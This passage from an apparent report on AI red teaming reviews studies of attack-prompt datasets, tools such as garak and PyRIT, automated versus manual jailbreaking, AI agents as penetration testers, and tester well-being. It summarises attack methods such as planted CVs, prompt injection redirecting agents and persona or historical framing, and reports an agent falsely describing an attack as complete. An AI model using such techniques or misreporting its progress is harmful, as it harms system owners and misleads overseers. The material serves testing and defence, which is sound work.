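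The value of p also changes when the attacker learns from each refusal. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes human attackers as often the most effective, because they adapt and bring knowledge of the subject. Its experiments include a contest with 40 challenges and 20,000 dollars in prizes. The limit of 1 per cent applies only to more attacks of the kind already tried, and repeating them does not extend it to a method that nobody on the team has thought of. The result therefore depends heavily on who wrote the attacks and what they thought to try.

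### Who writes the attack prompts?

Many testers use prompts from public collections. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had made or reused such collections. They searched Hugging Face and Papers with Code for red teaming datasets, listed 107 suitable people and invited 76, starting with those whose work was most downloaded or cited. Twelve of the interviewees had created a dataset and ten had reused one. Fifteen were PhD students, only three came from industry, and all had a background in computer science.

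Twenty of them treated red teaming as exploration, in which the possible prompts are practically endless and the tester needs a strategy for finding as many different failures as possible. The other two treated it as classification, in which the tester sets the categories of harm beforehand and measures how well results match the labels. For the recruiting tool, a tester using the first approach would look for a planted CV that nobody has tried before, while a tester using the second would assemble labelled examples of unacceptable letters and measure how reliably the employer's filter catches them.

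Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to training. They connect exploration with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for successful actions, and classification with natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle text. Their numbers fit this explanation only loosely. Four participants described their field as machine learning or reinforcement learning and fourteen as language models or natural language processing, so most of the fourteen must have been among the explorers. The two who chose classification did come from language processing, but two people are too few to show that their training was the reason.

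The interviews give stronger evidence about what participants left out. Nineteen of the 22 studied single prompts, which miss attacks that take several turns of conversation. Participants rarely considered where people would use the system or whom its output might harm, and none had worked with experts outside computer science on red teaming. Those who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm. One participant cared mainly about whether models would help with crimes and less about fake news about celebrities. That priority is sensible for a general chatbot, but a dataset built on it would not test whether someone could get the recruiting tool to raise a candidate's score.

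Reusing prompt collections also weakens the statistics. A participant who worked with BeaverTails, a popular collection of harmful questions, found that most of its harmful actions were rewordings of one another. Another found similar repetition in AdvBench, which many researchers use to test jailbreaks. A thousand prompts from such a collection give far fewer than a thousand independent tests.

These findings may not hold for engineers in companies. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues excluded work on security exploits and code generation, so they were unlikely to meet people who test tools and permissions. PhD students also have less reason than a company's engineers to think about a particular product and its customers. Still, companies use what the students produce. Derczynski and colleagues report that in 2023, when Inie and co-authors interviewed people who attacked language models, the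 main source of knowledge about how to do it was the online community, especially on Twitter and Discord. Published datasets are at least easier to inspect and repeat than advice in a chat channel.

### What garak and PyRIT automate

Derczynski and colleagues divide a garak scan into parts that different people can write. A generator is the model being tested, or any other program that takes in text and returns text. A probe sends it prompts designed to expose one kind of weakness, sometimes thousands in a run. A detector marks the replies that count as failures. Optional buffs alter the prompts before they reach the generator, for example by paraphrasing or encoding them. Test engineers have long done something similar to ordinary software, called fuzzing, which means feeding a program many altered inputs to see whether any makes it fail.

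Each profession can contribute to a scan with this design. A penetration tester could connect the recruiting tool as a generator, so that the scan covers the whole application, not just its model. A machine learning engineer could write a probe for leaks from the fine-tuning records. A test engineer could measure how often the detectors are wrong and rerun the scan whenever the developer changes the model.

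The detectors need that scrutiny. Some only search the reply for phrases such as "successfully jailbroken", and Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that these each recognise one known failure and miss new ones. Others are trained classifiers, which make the kinds of error that Chouldechova and colleagues describe. The most dependable detectors can check a fact. For example, when a model recommends a software package, garak can check whether it exists in the public index. This test has a clear answer, and it matters for security because an attacker could register an invented name and fill the package with malicious code.

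Microsoft's PyRIT is more of a kit for building attacks. According to Dheekonda and colleagues, the user picks a target, an attack strategy, converters that translate or encode the prompts, and a scorer that grades the replies. The user also has to know which attacks suit the target and how to combine the converters. They work for Dreadnode, a company with a competing product, so they have an interest in making PyRIT sound laborious, but somebody does have to make these choices. A team could reasonably use garak for a broad check after every release and PyRIT to investigate one harm in depth. The two tools overlap, since garak also has an attack model that adapts to the target's replies.

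Test engineers can also help decide what a set of prompts should contain by using coverage criteria, which are rules about the kinds of input a test must include. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, cite ASTRAL, a program that generates new prompts to meet such criteria and exposes substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed collections of prompts do. They add that the prompts should fit the product. A banking chatbot's success rate against questions unrelated to banking is a poor guide to the bank's security.

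### Do automated attacks work better than manual ones?

The largest comparison comes from Crucible, a website run by Dreadnode where people practise attacking AI systems. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges involving language models. In each challenge, the user tries to make a system reveal a secret string called a flag. Users solved a challenge 69.5 per cent of the time when they automated at least some of their attempts, compared with 47.6 per cent when they typed everything by hand.

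Those percentages count pairs of a user and a challenge. On single attempts, the success rate was about 2 per cent. Users used automation in only 347 of roughly 6,600 pairs. The success rate was 76.9 per cent in the 160 pairs where the user relied on automation alone, and 63.1 per cent in the 187 where the user combined it with manual work. Users may have added the second method because the first had failed, so the lower rate does not show that manual work makes automation less effective.

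The users also chose their own methods, so the groups may differ in skill and determination. People who can write a program to attack a model probably know more about the subject than the average visitor. Automated sessions averaged 472 attempts and manual ones eight, and somebody who typed three prompts and left would count as a manual failure. The labelling adds to this difference in attempts. Mulla and colleagues inferred users' methods from their behaviour, and at the first stage labelled every session with more than 1,000 requests automated and every session with ten or fewer manual. Part of the advantage of automated sessions may therefore come from the users' persistence.

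However, Mulla and colleagues think that users automated mainly when a challenge was hard, which would make the overall gap understate the advantage of automation. Automated attempts also did better on 25 of the 30 challenges when each was compared separately, though some of these had only one or two automated successes. Automation probably helps anyone who would otherwise stop after a few tries, but how much it helps is uncertain.

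Manual successes took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. The paper reports this as 5.2 times faster, although its medians give nearly eight. Easy challenges explain some of the gap, since people have little reason to write a program for a problem they can solve by hand in two minutes. The methods also succeeded in different ways. In one example, a program succeeded with its 614th variation on a database request, long after most people would have given up on the idea. In another, a person got the flag on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as a riddle.

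*The Attacker Moves Second* reports that people often outperform automated methods, especially when the defences change or depend on context. This is compatible with the Crucible results because the two compared different groups. Crucible's automated group consisted of people who had chosen an idea and written a program to pursue it, while many of the manual attempts came from casual visitors. *The Attacker Moves Second* compared motivated attackers with methods that run without them. A company could use both results by having a skilled person find a promising approach and a program try hundreds of variations on it, as Mulla and colleagues also recommend.

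### AI agents as testers

Newer tools also automate the choice of attack. A tester using the agent built by Dheekonda and colleagues describes the goal in ordinary language, and the agent selects from more than 45 attacks and 450 ways of altering a prompt, runs them and writes a report. In their case study, about 85 per cent of the agent's attacks on Meta's Llama Scout succeeded, and nobody had to write any code. They say that work that took weeks now takes hours. That is plausible for the programming, but the evidence is a single case study by the tool's maker, and the success rate has all the problems of comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues describe.

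Other agents carry out conventional penetration tests. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each against a server with an SQL injection flaw, a weak password and confidential files open to anybody. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three services in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and the small open model Qwen2.5-Coder in 25. An outage at Anthropic cut short Claude's other 39 runs, so its figure is a poor measure of its ability. Even the weakest model would be useful to someone prepared to repeat the test, because at a 25 per cent success rate, ten independent runs would have a 94 per cent chance of at least one success.

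An agent's own report of its progress is less dependable. In 52 of its runs, Qwen's output described the attack as complete before the model had exploited every service. A client who received such a report would think the untouched services had passed. Erdem's software also helped the models a good deal by listing the stages of the attack and prompting them to move on when they got stuck.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 81 papers on such agents. It concludes that agents still struggle with multi-stage attacks, and that flag-hunting challenges tend to overestimate what agents can do against real targets. One reason is that a model may have seen the solutions during training. In one study the survey lists, success fell by 29 per cent after memorised answers were removed. But the papers go back to 2023, and neither they nor Erdem's four models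 are a reliable guide to the limits of the newest systems. The warning about memorised answers will stay relevant for longer, because newer models can have seen more published solutions.

An agent that does the tester's job can also be attacked itself, because it reads text from the system it is testing and its output turns directly into commands. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath point out that existing safeguards for language models are mostly designed for conversations with a person watching, so they may not stop a hostile page from redirecting the agent towards another target. An employer that lets an agent test its recruiting tool would be sensible to have a security engineer restrict the agent's network access first.

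People still have to check whether a finding is real and whether the test covered what the report claims, because judging programs and Qwen have both made errors. The case for relying on people to invent new attacks is weaker. It rests on contests and on comparisons with automated methods from 2025 or earlier, and those methods are improving. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement human judgment and leave room for testers to develop their expertise. The concern is reasonable, since someone who has never attacked a model by hand may struggle to tell when an automated report is wrong, but the paper supports it with argument rather than measurement.

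There is less evidence about whether an agent can decide what to test. Crucible's users knew they were looking for a flag, Erdem told his models which stages to go through, and Dheekonda's agent waits for a person to describe the goal. None of these experiments shows whether an agent left alone with the recruiting tool would check whether a stranger could get a rejected candidate's file.

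## When does a test need subject experts, linguists or ordinary users?

Somebody has to decide which failures a test should look for, whether a person or an agent carries it out. Security staff and engineers know that a stranger should not be able to open a rejected candidate's file, but they may not know that a diet plan is dangerous for a particular patient or that a remark about a candidate's university is an insult.

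### When security staff and engineers are not enough

A test needs a subject expert when nobody on the team can tell a dangerous answer from a safe one. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person with a history of eating disorders asking for dieting advice. A plan that suits most adults could harm this person, and a penetration tester isn't trained to recognize where the danger begins. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which medical professionals helped test healthcare systems and found critical risks that technical teams had overlooked.

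If the expert can write down what makes an answer dangerous, other testers can apply her criteria and send her only the doubtful cases. An employment lawyer could probably write such criteria for the recruiting tool's rejection letters. When the danger depends on details that nobody can list in advance, the expert has to read the answers herself.

Other attacks and harms depend on a language or a culture. The Microsoft testers extracted function names with prompts in a language that has little training text, a weakness that a team working only in English would probably have missed. In South Korea, *jibangdae* is a derogatory term for universities outside the Seoul area, and according to Kim and colleagues, their graduates often face discriminatory screening when they apply for jobs. One tester in their study had a model play an interviewer mocking a graduate who could not hide a regional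 dialect. Somebody testing a Korean version of the recruiting tool from abroad might check whether it treats men and women alike and never think of the university's location. Translating English prompts into Korean would not supply what a linguist could say about which words and spellings reveal a region, or what a graduate of a regional university knows about when an interviewer is likely to bring it up.

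Ordinary users matter most when the person likely to misuse a product is a customer with an everyday motive. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes a practitioner who gave a program a short description of a product designer. The program turned it into a request for help with a speech against the needs of disabled people, on the grounds that accessibility work was taking up too much of the designer's time. The model complied, although the request contained no encoding or other technical trick. A security tester used to imitating criminals might not think of an irritated employee. Customers can also have problems without misusing the product. Gillespie and colleagues mention Air Canada, which was held liable in 2024 for an incorrect claim by its customer support chatbot.

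### The sociotechnical argument

Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research think these gaps come from how companies organise testing as well as from missing skills. They call AI red teaming "sociotechnical", meaning its results depend on people and institutions as much as on the technology. Their essay makes an argument that draws on their earlier research into related work, but it does not report a new study.

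Every test relies on a value judgment about what counts as harm. Red teams had to write their own lists of harms while product designers were still working out what to look for, and companies seldom explain how they made those choices. Social media companies went through something similar when they began content moderation, the removal of harmful posts. They first relied on their own engineers and other employees, who often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced. In the earliest days, the rule was roughly to remove a post if it made the reviewer feel bad.

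The essay then discusses who does the testing and on what terms. Employees usually have secure jobs, but they may be unable to refuse a testing assignment or criticise the product in public. Contractors, often overseas, have less protection, and companies may compensate outside experts with prestige or free use of the model. These conditions complicate the obvious remedy for the problem of values, which is to invite the people a system might harm to take part. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can easily become exploitation.

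The essay's remaining concern is psychological harm to testers, who may have to imagine being a harasser or a trafficker, plan what that person would do, and read what the model produces. Automation could spare people some of this, but the essay warns that it could also make the remaining human testers easier to overlook and divert money from supporting them.

The comparison with content moderation fits testers who spend the day getting a model to write racist abuse, but not those who check whether the recruiting tool's database accepts connections from the internet. The essay's doubt that anyone can ever fully automate judgments about harm is a prediction that better models could weaken, though people would still have to settle who chooses the harms.

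### The case for a narrow security test

A security manager could accept much of this argument and still want to keep such harms out of a penetration test. A test with a narrow scope produces findings that a particular team can fix and a tester can recheck. If the report on the recruiting tool lists an exposed database next to a condescending letter, the client has no common scale for ranking them, and the programmers who can secure the database may have no authority over the letter's tone. A longer list of findings would also not give clients more time to fix them, and Cobalt's clients already left most of their high-risk AI findings open.

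Gillespie and colleagues say it is unclear how many of the problems that red teams find have been dealt with. They also mention critics who call red teaming "security theater", a performance that reassures the public without making the product safer. An exercise with hundreds of participants and no plan for the results would be especially open to that criticism.

This is a good reason to keep the reports separate, but not to test only for security. Leaving discrimination out of the scope does not make the tool less likely to discriminate, and doing so is a judgment about which harms matter. One practitioner interviewed by Deng and colleagues distinguished tests by purpose, separating the search for weaknesses to deliberate attack from the search for what goes wrong in everyday use. The employer could commission a narrow penetration test and a separate review of the tool's letters and scores,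 each with a manager who can act on it. The scope of the penetration test should state which harms it excludes and who will look for them, or the second review may never happen.

### Does a tester's background change what a test finds?

It seems obvious that people with different backgrounds will find different problems, but this is hard to measure because they also differ in skill and patience. The first *PersonaTeaming* paper (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) avoided this difficulty by simulating the testers.

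The experiment built on RainbowPlus, a program that uses a language model to rewrite harmful requests according to a category of harm and a style of attack. The researchers guided the rewriting with a persona, a written description of an imaginary person. Two personas were experts (a political strategist and a historical revisionist) and two were ordinary users (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor). In other runs, the software generated personas to suit each request. Each run produced 2,000 prompts from at most 150 starting requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the prompts, answered them and judged whether the answers were unsafe. In 2026, Deng and colleagues repeated the comparison on six models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families.

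| Persona added to RainbowPlus | Unsafe answers, GPT-4o (2025) | Unsafe answers, average of six models (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 15% |
| Political strategist | 18% | 21% |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 26% |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 14% |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 13% |
| Experts invented by the software | 23% | 22% |
| Ordinary users invented by the software | 15% | 16% |

The expert personas did better than no persona in both years. The mother and the yoga instructor did slightly better than no persona in 2025, but both averaged slightly worse in 2026. The 2025 advantage was weak evidence, because the 2,000 prompts were rewordings of at most 150 requests.

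The invented ordinary users produced the most varied prompts in both years, although the measure of variety only counted how often prompts repeated the same words. Deng and colleagues suggest that details such as age and family make prompts more varied, while a stated motive makes them more likely to succeed. The historical revisionist, which had the best result, moved requests into the past, and the successful prompts in the runs without a persona also relied heavily on historical settings. The persona may just have made the program use an effective technique more often.

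No real strategist or yoga instructor took part in these runs, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the personas could be stereotyped. The results show that giving a model a description of a person changes what it writes. This is an easy way to widen an automated test, but it is not evidence for or against hiring real strategists or yoga instructors as testers.

The 2026 paper also includes a study of 11 practitioners who already tested AI systems for companies. They wrote their own personas and edited the prompts that the software produced. All of them said the software suggested directions they would not have thought of, even though the personas were theirs. But one said that most of the prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group. Participants who edited more prompts tended to succeed more often, while those who wrote more personas tended to succeed less often. With only 11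 people, this is weak evidence about where testers should spend their time. Everyone worked by hand first, then with RainbowTeaming's fixed categories, and then with personas, so practice could explain part of any improvement.

Kim and colleagues worked with 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities, a group that is itself stereotyped. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to get commercial chatbots to produce harmful statements about people like them. The participants made 82 attacks and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. Some attacks clearly drew on experience. One participant, a tutor who had heard that parents in a certain area wanted tutors from prestigious universities, had a model play a parent gossiping after an interview. The model's reply described the tutor as shabby and lacking confidence, though the prompt had mentioned neither.

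The study does not show that insiders find more failures than outsiders, because no graduates of Seoul universities attempted the same task. The participants also judged whether their own attacks had succeeded. Many explicitly asked for discriminatory remarks, so the 63 per cent success rate is a poor guide to how often a chatbot would insult an unsuspecting applicant.

There is better evidence that background affects how people judge an answer. In earlier research that Kim and colleagues cite, members of a stereotyped group rated a conversation as more harmful than outsiders did. Both groups read the same text, so better attacks cannot explain the difference. This does not prove that the members were right, but a team of only outsiders would have reported less harm.

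Earlier exercises relied on large numbers of people. Meta used about 350 testers for Llama 2 in 2023. Gillespie and colleagues report that the organisers of that year's DEF CON exercise, which drew more than 2,000 volunteers, removed technical barriers so that novices, even children, could take part alongside security consultants and doctoral students. The event showed that organisers could assemble a more varied group than most companies employ. However, attendance figures don't show what the novices found that the professionals missed, and the models tested in 2023 are long out of date.

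### What outside testers cost

The Korean study gives some idea of the expense. Kim and colleagues advertised on two online communities and selected 20 of the 117 people who responded. They paid each participant 38 dollars, or 760 dollars in total, for sessions of two to two and a half hours. Staff time must have cost far more, because researchers taught each participant for 20 minutes, watched for signs of distress and interviewed them afterwards. While attacking, participants averaged about one attack every 11 minutes. A scanner such as garak is far faster, but somebody would first have to write prompts about regional universities.

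Experienced testers can be harder to find than members of the public. Deng and colleagues describe recruiting practitioners as extremely difficult, and they found the 11 in their study through personal contacts.

Non-specialists also need a briefing, and its content affects what they find. Most of the Korean participants got stuck at first and improved quickly after one success. They had templates for several kinds of attack, with examples from unrelated subjects to avoid steering them. They said examples about regional universities would have helped more. An employer could provide such examples, but the testers might then submit only variations on them.

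The quality of the results varies too. One participant failed at every attack. Others rated an answer as safe because it cited statistics, even when it had upset them, and some wondered whether the model was right. Kim and colleagues had everyone save the full conversation and write down the reason for each rating. These records let a second person check each rating, and in a security test they would also let a penetration tester try to reproduce the attack.

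### How the work affects testers

After 45 minutes, the Korean participants reported significantly more distress and negative emotion than before, and both effects were large by the usual standards. They also thought less of their group's standing, but their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Yet 14 said the session was too short, and some felt proud to have helped. Succeeding could be more upsetting than failing because it meant reading a convincing insult. Nobody reported sustained distress, but the study had no comparison group and did not follow participants over time.

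The most detailed evidence on people who do this as a job comes from Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*. In 2023 they surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or tested AI systems, and interviewed 22. Those who spent longer with the material slept worse, although average sleep was between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. Interviewees described moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own moral code. Some testers felt worse about themselves as they got better at making a model produce harmful text.

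Only nine of the 67 were red teamers, and they spent a median of 15 hours a week with such material, while most of the group spent 30 to 40. When Zhang and colleagues presented their findings to 14 workers, moral injury was among the problems they were least inclined to recognise. Only one of the 14 described their role as testing AI, so their responses are weak evidence about testers. *I've Seen Enough* (2025), a study of content moderators, suggests that the work may put some people at higher risk of mental illness, but does not claim that moderation causes it. The study recommends extending moderators' protections to red teamers.

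Testing can affect people even though they know that they are talking to a machine. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual character. The participants showed physical signs of stress even when the character was only text on a screen, though less than when they could see and hear it. But the paper also reports that the red teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks.

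Zhang and colleagues recommend telling applicants what material they will see, training them to cope with it, and letting them adjust their tools to limit exposure. Employers should also offer flexible support and contact with colleagues, show workers what their findings achieved, and give them a way to advance. One tester in the study found it easier to use a prepared list of prompts because the tester had not had to invent them. Some practitioners in the *PersonaTeaming* study got similar relief from writing about a fictional character, and one of them held back when writing as "I". However, Deng and colleagues note that such prompts may be less like what real users would type.

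Pendse and colleagues borrow further protections from other professions. Actors have routines for leaving a role behind, and a tester could likewise use a separate computer profile for hostile prompts and talk to colleagues afterwards. Employers can vary therapists' cases so that no therapist deals with the same kind of suffering all the time. Conflict photographers learn their own signs of strain and reduce their exposure when these appear. The proposals are sensible, but they rest on analogy, and Pendse and colleagues did not test them on red teamers.

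Testers do not always use the support they are offered. Everyone in the *AURA* survey had access to professional help, but only five of the nine red teamers had used it. One interviewee said that the well-being sessions were not open to staff from outside suppliers. Gillespie and colleagues reject the claim that an event was safe because nobody visited the therapists on call. They add that confidentiality agreements have kept content workers from speaking about their conditions. Pendse and colleagues suggest that testers may still be free to discuss how the work felt if they do not reveal the weaknesses they found. An employer could say so in the contract.

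How much support testers need depends on the test. A penetration tester who plants CVs in the recruiting tool will rarely see anything disturbing. If the employer asks graduates of regional universities to make the tool insult people like them, it should arrange support beforehand and pay them in full even if they stop early, as Kim and colleagues promised their participants.

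## Is AI red teaming a profession of its own?

An employer that wants its recruiting tool tested for both break-ins and insulting letters may hope to hire one person to do both. Such people appear to exist, since training companies now sell courses and certificates in "AI red teaming". If the work is a branch of security testing, the employer can look for a good penetration tester and pay for some extra training. But a security firm that has recently added AI to its services may not have the right staff if the work is a profession of its own.

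### Who took up the work

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 people who were deliberately making language models misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers started with the people most active in online discussions of the subject and asked each one to suggest others. Interviews lasted almost an hour on average, and the researchers asked participants to attack a model on a shared screen and explain what they were doing.

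Some participants had related jobs, such as penetration tester, machine learning engineer and research scientist. Others included an artist, a game designer, a startup founder and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates, and one had dropped out of community college. Twenty-four were men, partly because the researchers approached twelve practitioners who were not men and only four agreed to talk.

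Participants in the study by Inie and colleagues had no common name for what they were doing. Six called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming, four called it prompt injection, and individual participants suggested scrying, spellcasting and fairness evaluation. The researchers settled on "LLM red teaming" (LLM stands for large language model) and gave it five features: it looks for a model's limits, it is non-malicious, people do it by hand, it is a team effort, and it takes an "alchemist mindset", a willingness to mix ingredients without knowing why some mixtures work.

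Part of this definition follows from how the researchers chose their participants. People planning crimes were unlikely to post their jailbreaks in public, and the researchers deliberately studied prompts written by hand, so they were bound to find a manual, non-malicious activity. "Team" is also used loosely, since many participants had no formal team but copied and altered each other's prompts and were careful to give credit. One participant thought the whole scene consisted of about a dozen active people on Twitter.

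The interviews are more informative about motives. Most participants attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many also worried about the harm language models could do, and one wanted to stop the head of OpenAI from believing he had his models under control. Some already did the work for a company, and one said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this."

Their working habits would have surprised a penetration tester. Most had no system for recording their prompts and results, though many thought they should have one. Most non-professionals spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on an attack. The professionals had no established method for language models either. One said their team had used an academic framework on earlier AI systems, but started over with language models and did what Twitter users had been doing for six months.

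The study can't be used to estimate what share of testers came from security, because Inie and colleagues used a method meant for describing an activity, not for counting the people who do it. People who tested models quietly inside companies would also have been hard to find through Twitter. But the mix of jobs does show that people could do the work without a background in security or machine learning. Inie and colleagues cite a study by Yu and co-authors in which 92 people tried to jailbreak models. Participants without computing training could succeed, but those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to do better, so there was probably some skill to learn.

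### What has changed since the interviews

Formal teams for attacking language models barely existed when Inie and colleagues began their study. By 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues could draw on tests of 100 products at Microsoft alone. Testers have also automated much of what the participants in Inie's study did by hand, so a definition of red teaming that requires manual work would now exclude much of what people do with garak or PyRIT.

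The target has changed too. The participants mostly attacked chatbots and could tell from the reply whether they had succeeded. Somebody testing an agent may need permission to check a database or a mail server to find out what it did. One participant had already seen an early version of this problem after explaining prompt injection to some acquaintances. They tried it on a website that wrote and illustrated children's stories, and the site began producing pictures of beheadings.

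Participants had also started to rank failures in ways that a security tester would recognise. If a user needs twenty turns of goading to get an insult out of a chatbot, the insult will probably not shock that user, but a system that reveals sensitive information after twenty turns is still dangerous. Some participants were beginning to think about who gets hurt and what an attacker gains, even without much contact with the security profession.

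### The case for making it part of cyber red teaming

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI and cyber red teams should merge. They call AI red teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming, meaning that it is the same activity applied to a new kind of technology. Most of these researchers work at Carnegie Mellon University, several of them at its US government-funded Software Engineering Institute.

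They argue that an attacker exploits whichever part of a system is weakest. Someone who wants the recruiting tool's files will use a planted CV or an unpatched server, whichever works. A team that tests only the model, or only the software, therefore fails to imitate a real attacker. It can also miss flaws that appear only when individually secure components are combined.

The rest of the argument is about the methods and tools cybersecurity already has. Its red teams agree rules of engagement with the client. They practise adversary emulation, in which the team writes down a particular attacker's goals, resources and habits and then copies them. When they find a flaw in somebody else's product, they can use coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they tell the supplier privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. They also have large, well-maintained collections of attack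 tools such as Kali Linux and Metasploit. Sinha and colleagues say that extending all this to AI would be quicker and cheaper than starting again, and that cyber red teaming has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and connected household devices.

Their best example concerns disclosure. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues suggest that better coordination might have prevented this. The hobbyists of 2022 often had no client and no agreed channel for reports, and many posted what they found.

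Adversary emulation could also save effort. Sinha and colleagues repeat the criticism that jailbreak research rarely considers whether an attacker could get the same text from a web search. A team that had first profiled its attacker would ask this before spending a week on the jailbreak. It would probably spend more time on the recruiting tool's access to email.

Sinha and colleagues argue that security procedures can handle AI flaws that cannot be fixed, because the profession has lived with unfixable flaws for years. Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, has no known general fix. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the internet's networks, is insecure by design but too entrenched to replace. In both cases, companies block the attacks they know about, make others harder to carry out and add further layers of defence. For AI, Sinha and colleagues propose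 treating each unfixable weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate vulnerability within it, much as existing security catalogues do.

That is a fair answer, but the paper is too harsh elsewhere. It describes free AI testing tools as largely unmaintained research code, yet Microsoft's team was already using one such tool, PyRIT, in its operations. Some of the group also recommend a procedure for coordinated disclosure that their employer, the Software Engineering Institute, helped to write and covered in a well-known guide. This connection doesn't make the procedure worse, but people from outside security might describe its limits differently.

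### What 168 papers can show

The paper's figures come from an earlier review by nearly the same group, which compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming. Every AI paper reported a team exploiting an AI component, while no cyber paper did. None of the AI papers reported pre-engagement work (such as agreeing rules with a client), scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of a conventional flaw. Sinha and colleagues conclude that each community has what the other lacks, and that the two work mostly apart, with their own conferences and researchers.

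These figures describe what people publish, which can differ a lot from what they do. A researcher who invents a jailbreak can test it on a model on her own computer without any rules of engagement. A consultant who signs such rules every week has little reason to write a paper about them, and the client's contract may forbid it. In practice, AI red teams and penetration testers sometimes do each other's work. Microsoft's AI red team scanned the services behind a video application and exploited an outdated component, and Cobalt's penetration testers were reporting prompt injections by 2024.

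The way reviewers sort papers could also produce part of this result. If they class a paper as AI red teaming because it attacks a model, every AI paper will attack a model and hardly any cyber paper will. Some of the zeros may therefore have been almost inevitable.

The comparison is better evidence of what a newcomer can learn from reading. A student who read all 99 AI papers would learn many ways to manipulate a model, but would see no example of how to agree a scope with a client or search the surrounding servers. The cyber papers teach those skills but don't cover the model. Someone testing the recruiting tool needs both kinds of knowledge, and in 2025 would have had trouble finding them in one place.

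### The case for a separate discipline

Opponents of merging AI and cybersecurity red teaming argue that AI systems differ in kind from ordinary software, so each red team should concentrate on the problems peculiar to its own field. As examples, Sinha and colleagues cite Longpre and co-authors, who want new centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and Bucknall and Trager, who support separate bug bounties with different rules and expectations for people who attack AI. They also cite Peterson, who argues on the website of the AI security company TrojAI that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly.

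Much of the evidence about how language models fail supports the premise. Sinha and colleagues themselves say that models fail in ways people do not predict and often cannot explain afterwards, whereas a common software flaw tends to come from an isolated mistake, such as not checking a user's input. Procedures that suit isolated mistakes can work badly for models. A disclosure office that expects a reproducible fault might reject a report of an attack that works one time in twenty. A bounty programme that pays only the first person to report a flaw has to decide whether two wordings of the same injection count as the same flaw.

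One person whom Inie and colleagues interviewed also felt that manual AI red teaming was "different in spirit" from cybersecurity red teaming. The interviewee was describing people who probe a model by hand to see what it will do, and who may have no particular adversary in mind. That description fits much of the testing for biased or harmful output, where the person who triggers the failure may be an ordinary customer.

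Sinha and colleagues answer that even if the systems differ in kind, their vulnerabilities do not, because adversaries follow the path of least resistance through either. This conclusion doesn't follow. A burglar will use a door or a window, whichever is weaker, but locksmiths and glaziers still learn different trades. The fact that attackers will use any weakness is a reason to test the whole system in one exercise, but it is little evidence about whether one person should be able to test every part or whether all the testers need the same training.

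The argument also depends on there being an attacker. If the recruiting tool gives older applicants lower scores without anyone interfering, adversary emulation will not reveal the problem. Sinha and colleagues accept that AI brings social and psychological risks beyond the usual scope of cybersecurity, and advise red teams that address these risks to consult psychologists, sociologists, chemists or virologists. They also say teams should protect testers from disturbing material and offer help to those who have seen it. A cyber red team that did all this would be doing much of what its critics want from a separate discipline.

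The separatists' proposals would make some flaws harder to report. Suppose a tester finds that a planted CV makes the recruiting tool send email, and that it can do so only because a programmer set a permission wrongly. With separate disclosure centres for AI and software flaws, the tester would have to decide which kind this is, and either centre could send the report to the other. Many of the worst attacks on language model systems combine both kinds of flaw. Premature rules can harm a young field, but requiring testers to get written permission and keep records doesn't limit what they may type into the model.

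Both sides therefore seem right about different parts of the work. AI red teaming fits within security when it aims to find out what an attacker could do to a system, provided the team includes someone who understands models and the reporting procedures allow for flaws with no complete fix. Sinha and colleagues already recommend longer disclosure periods and involving more parties in each disclosure, so the remaining dispute is mostly about who should run the office that receives the reports. Judging whether advice is medically dangerous or a letter is insulting is not security work, even if the team doing it calls itself a red team.

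### How official lists of jobs treat it

NIST maintains a catalogue of cybersecurity work called the NICE framework, which employers and training companies use to describe jobs in the same terms. A work role in the catalogue consists of tasks and the knowledge and skills they require. A competency area contains only knowledge and skills, which people in many work roles can use.

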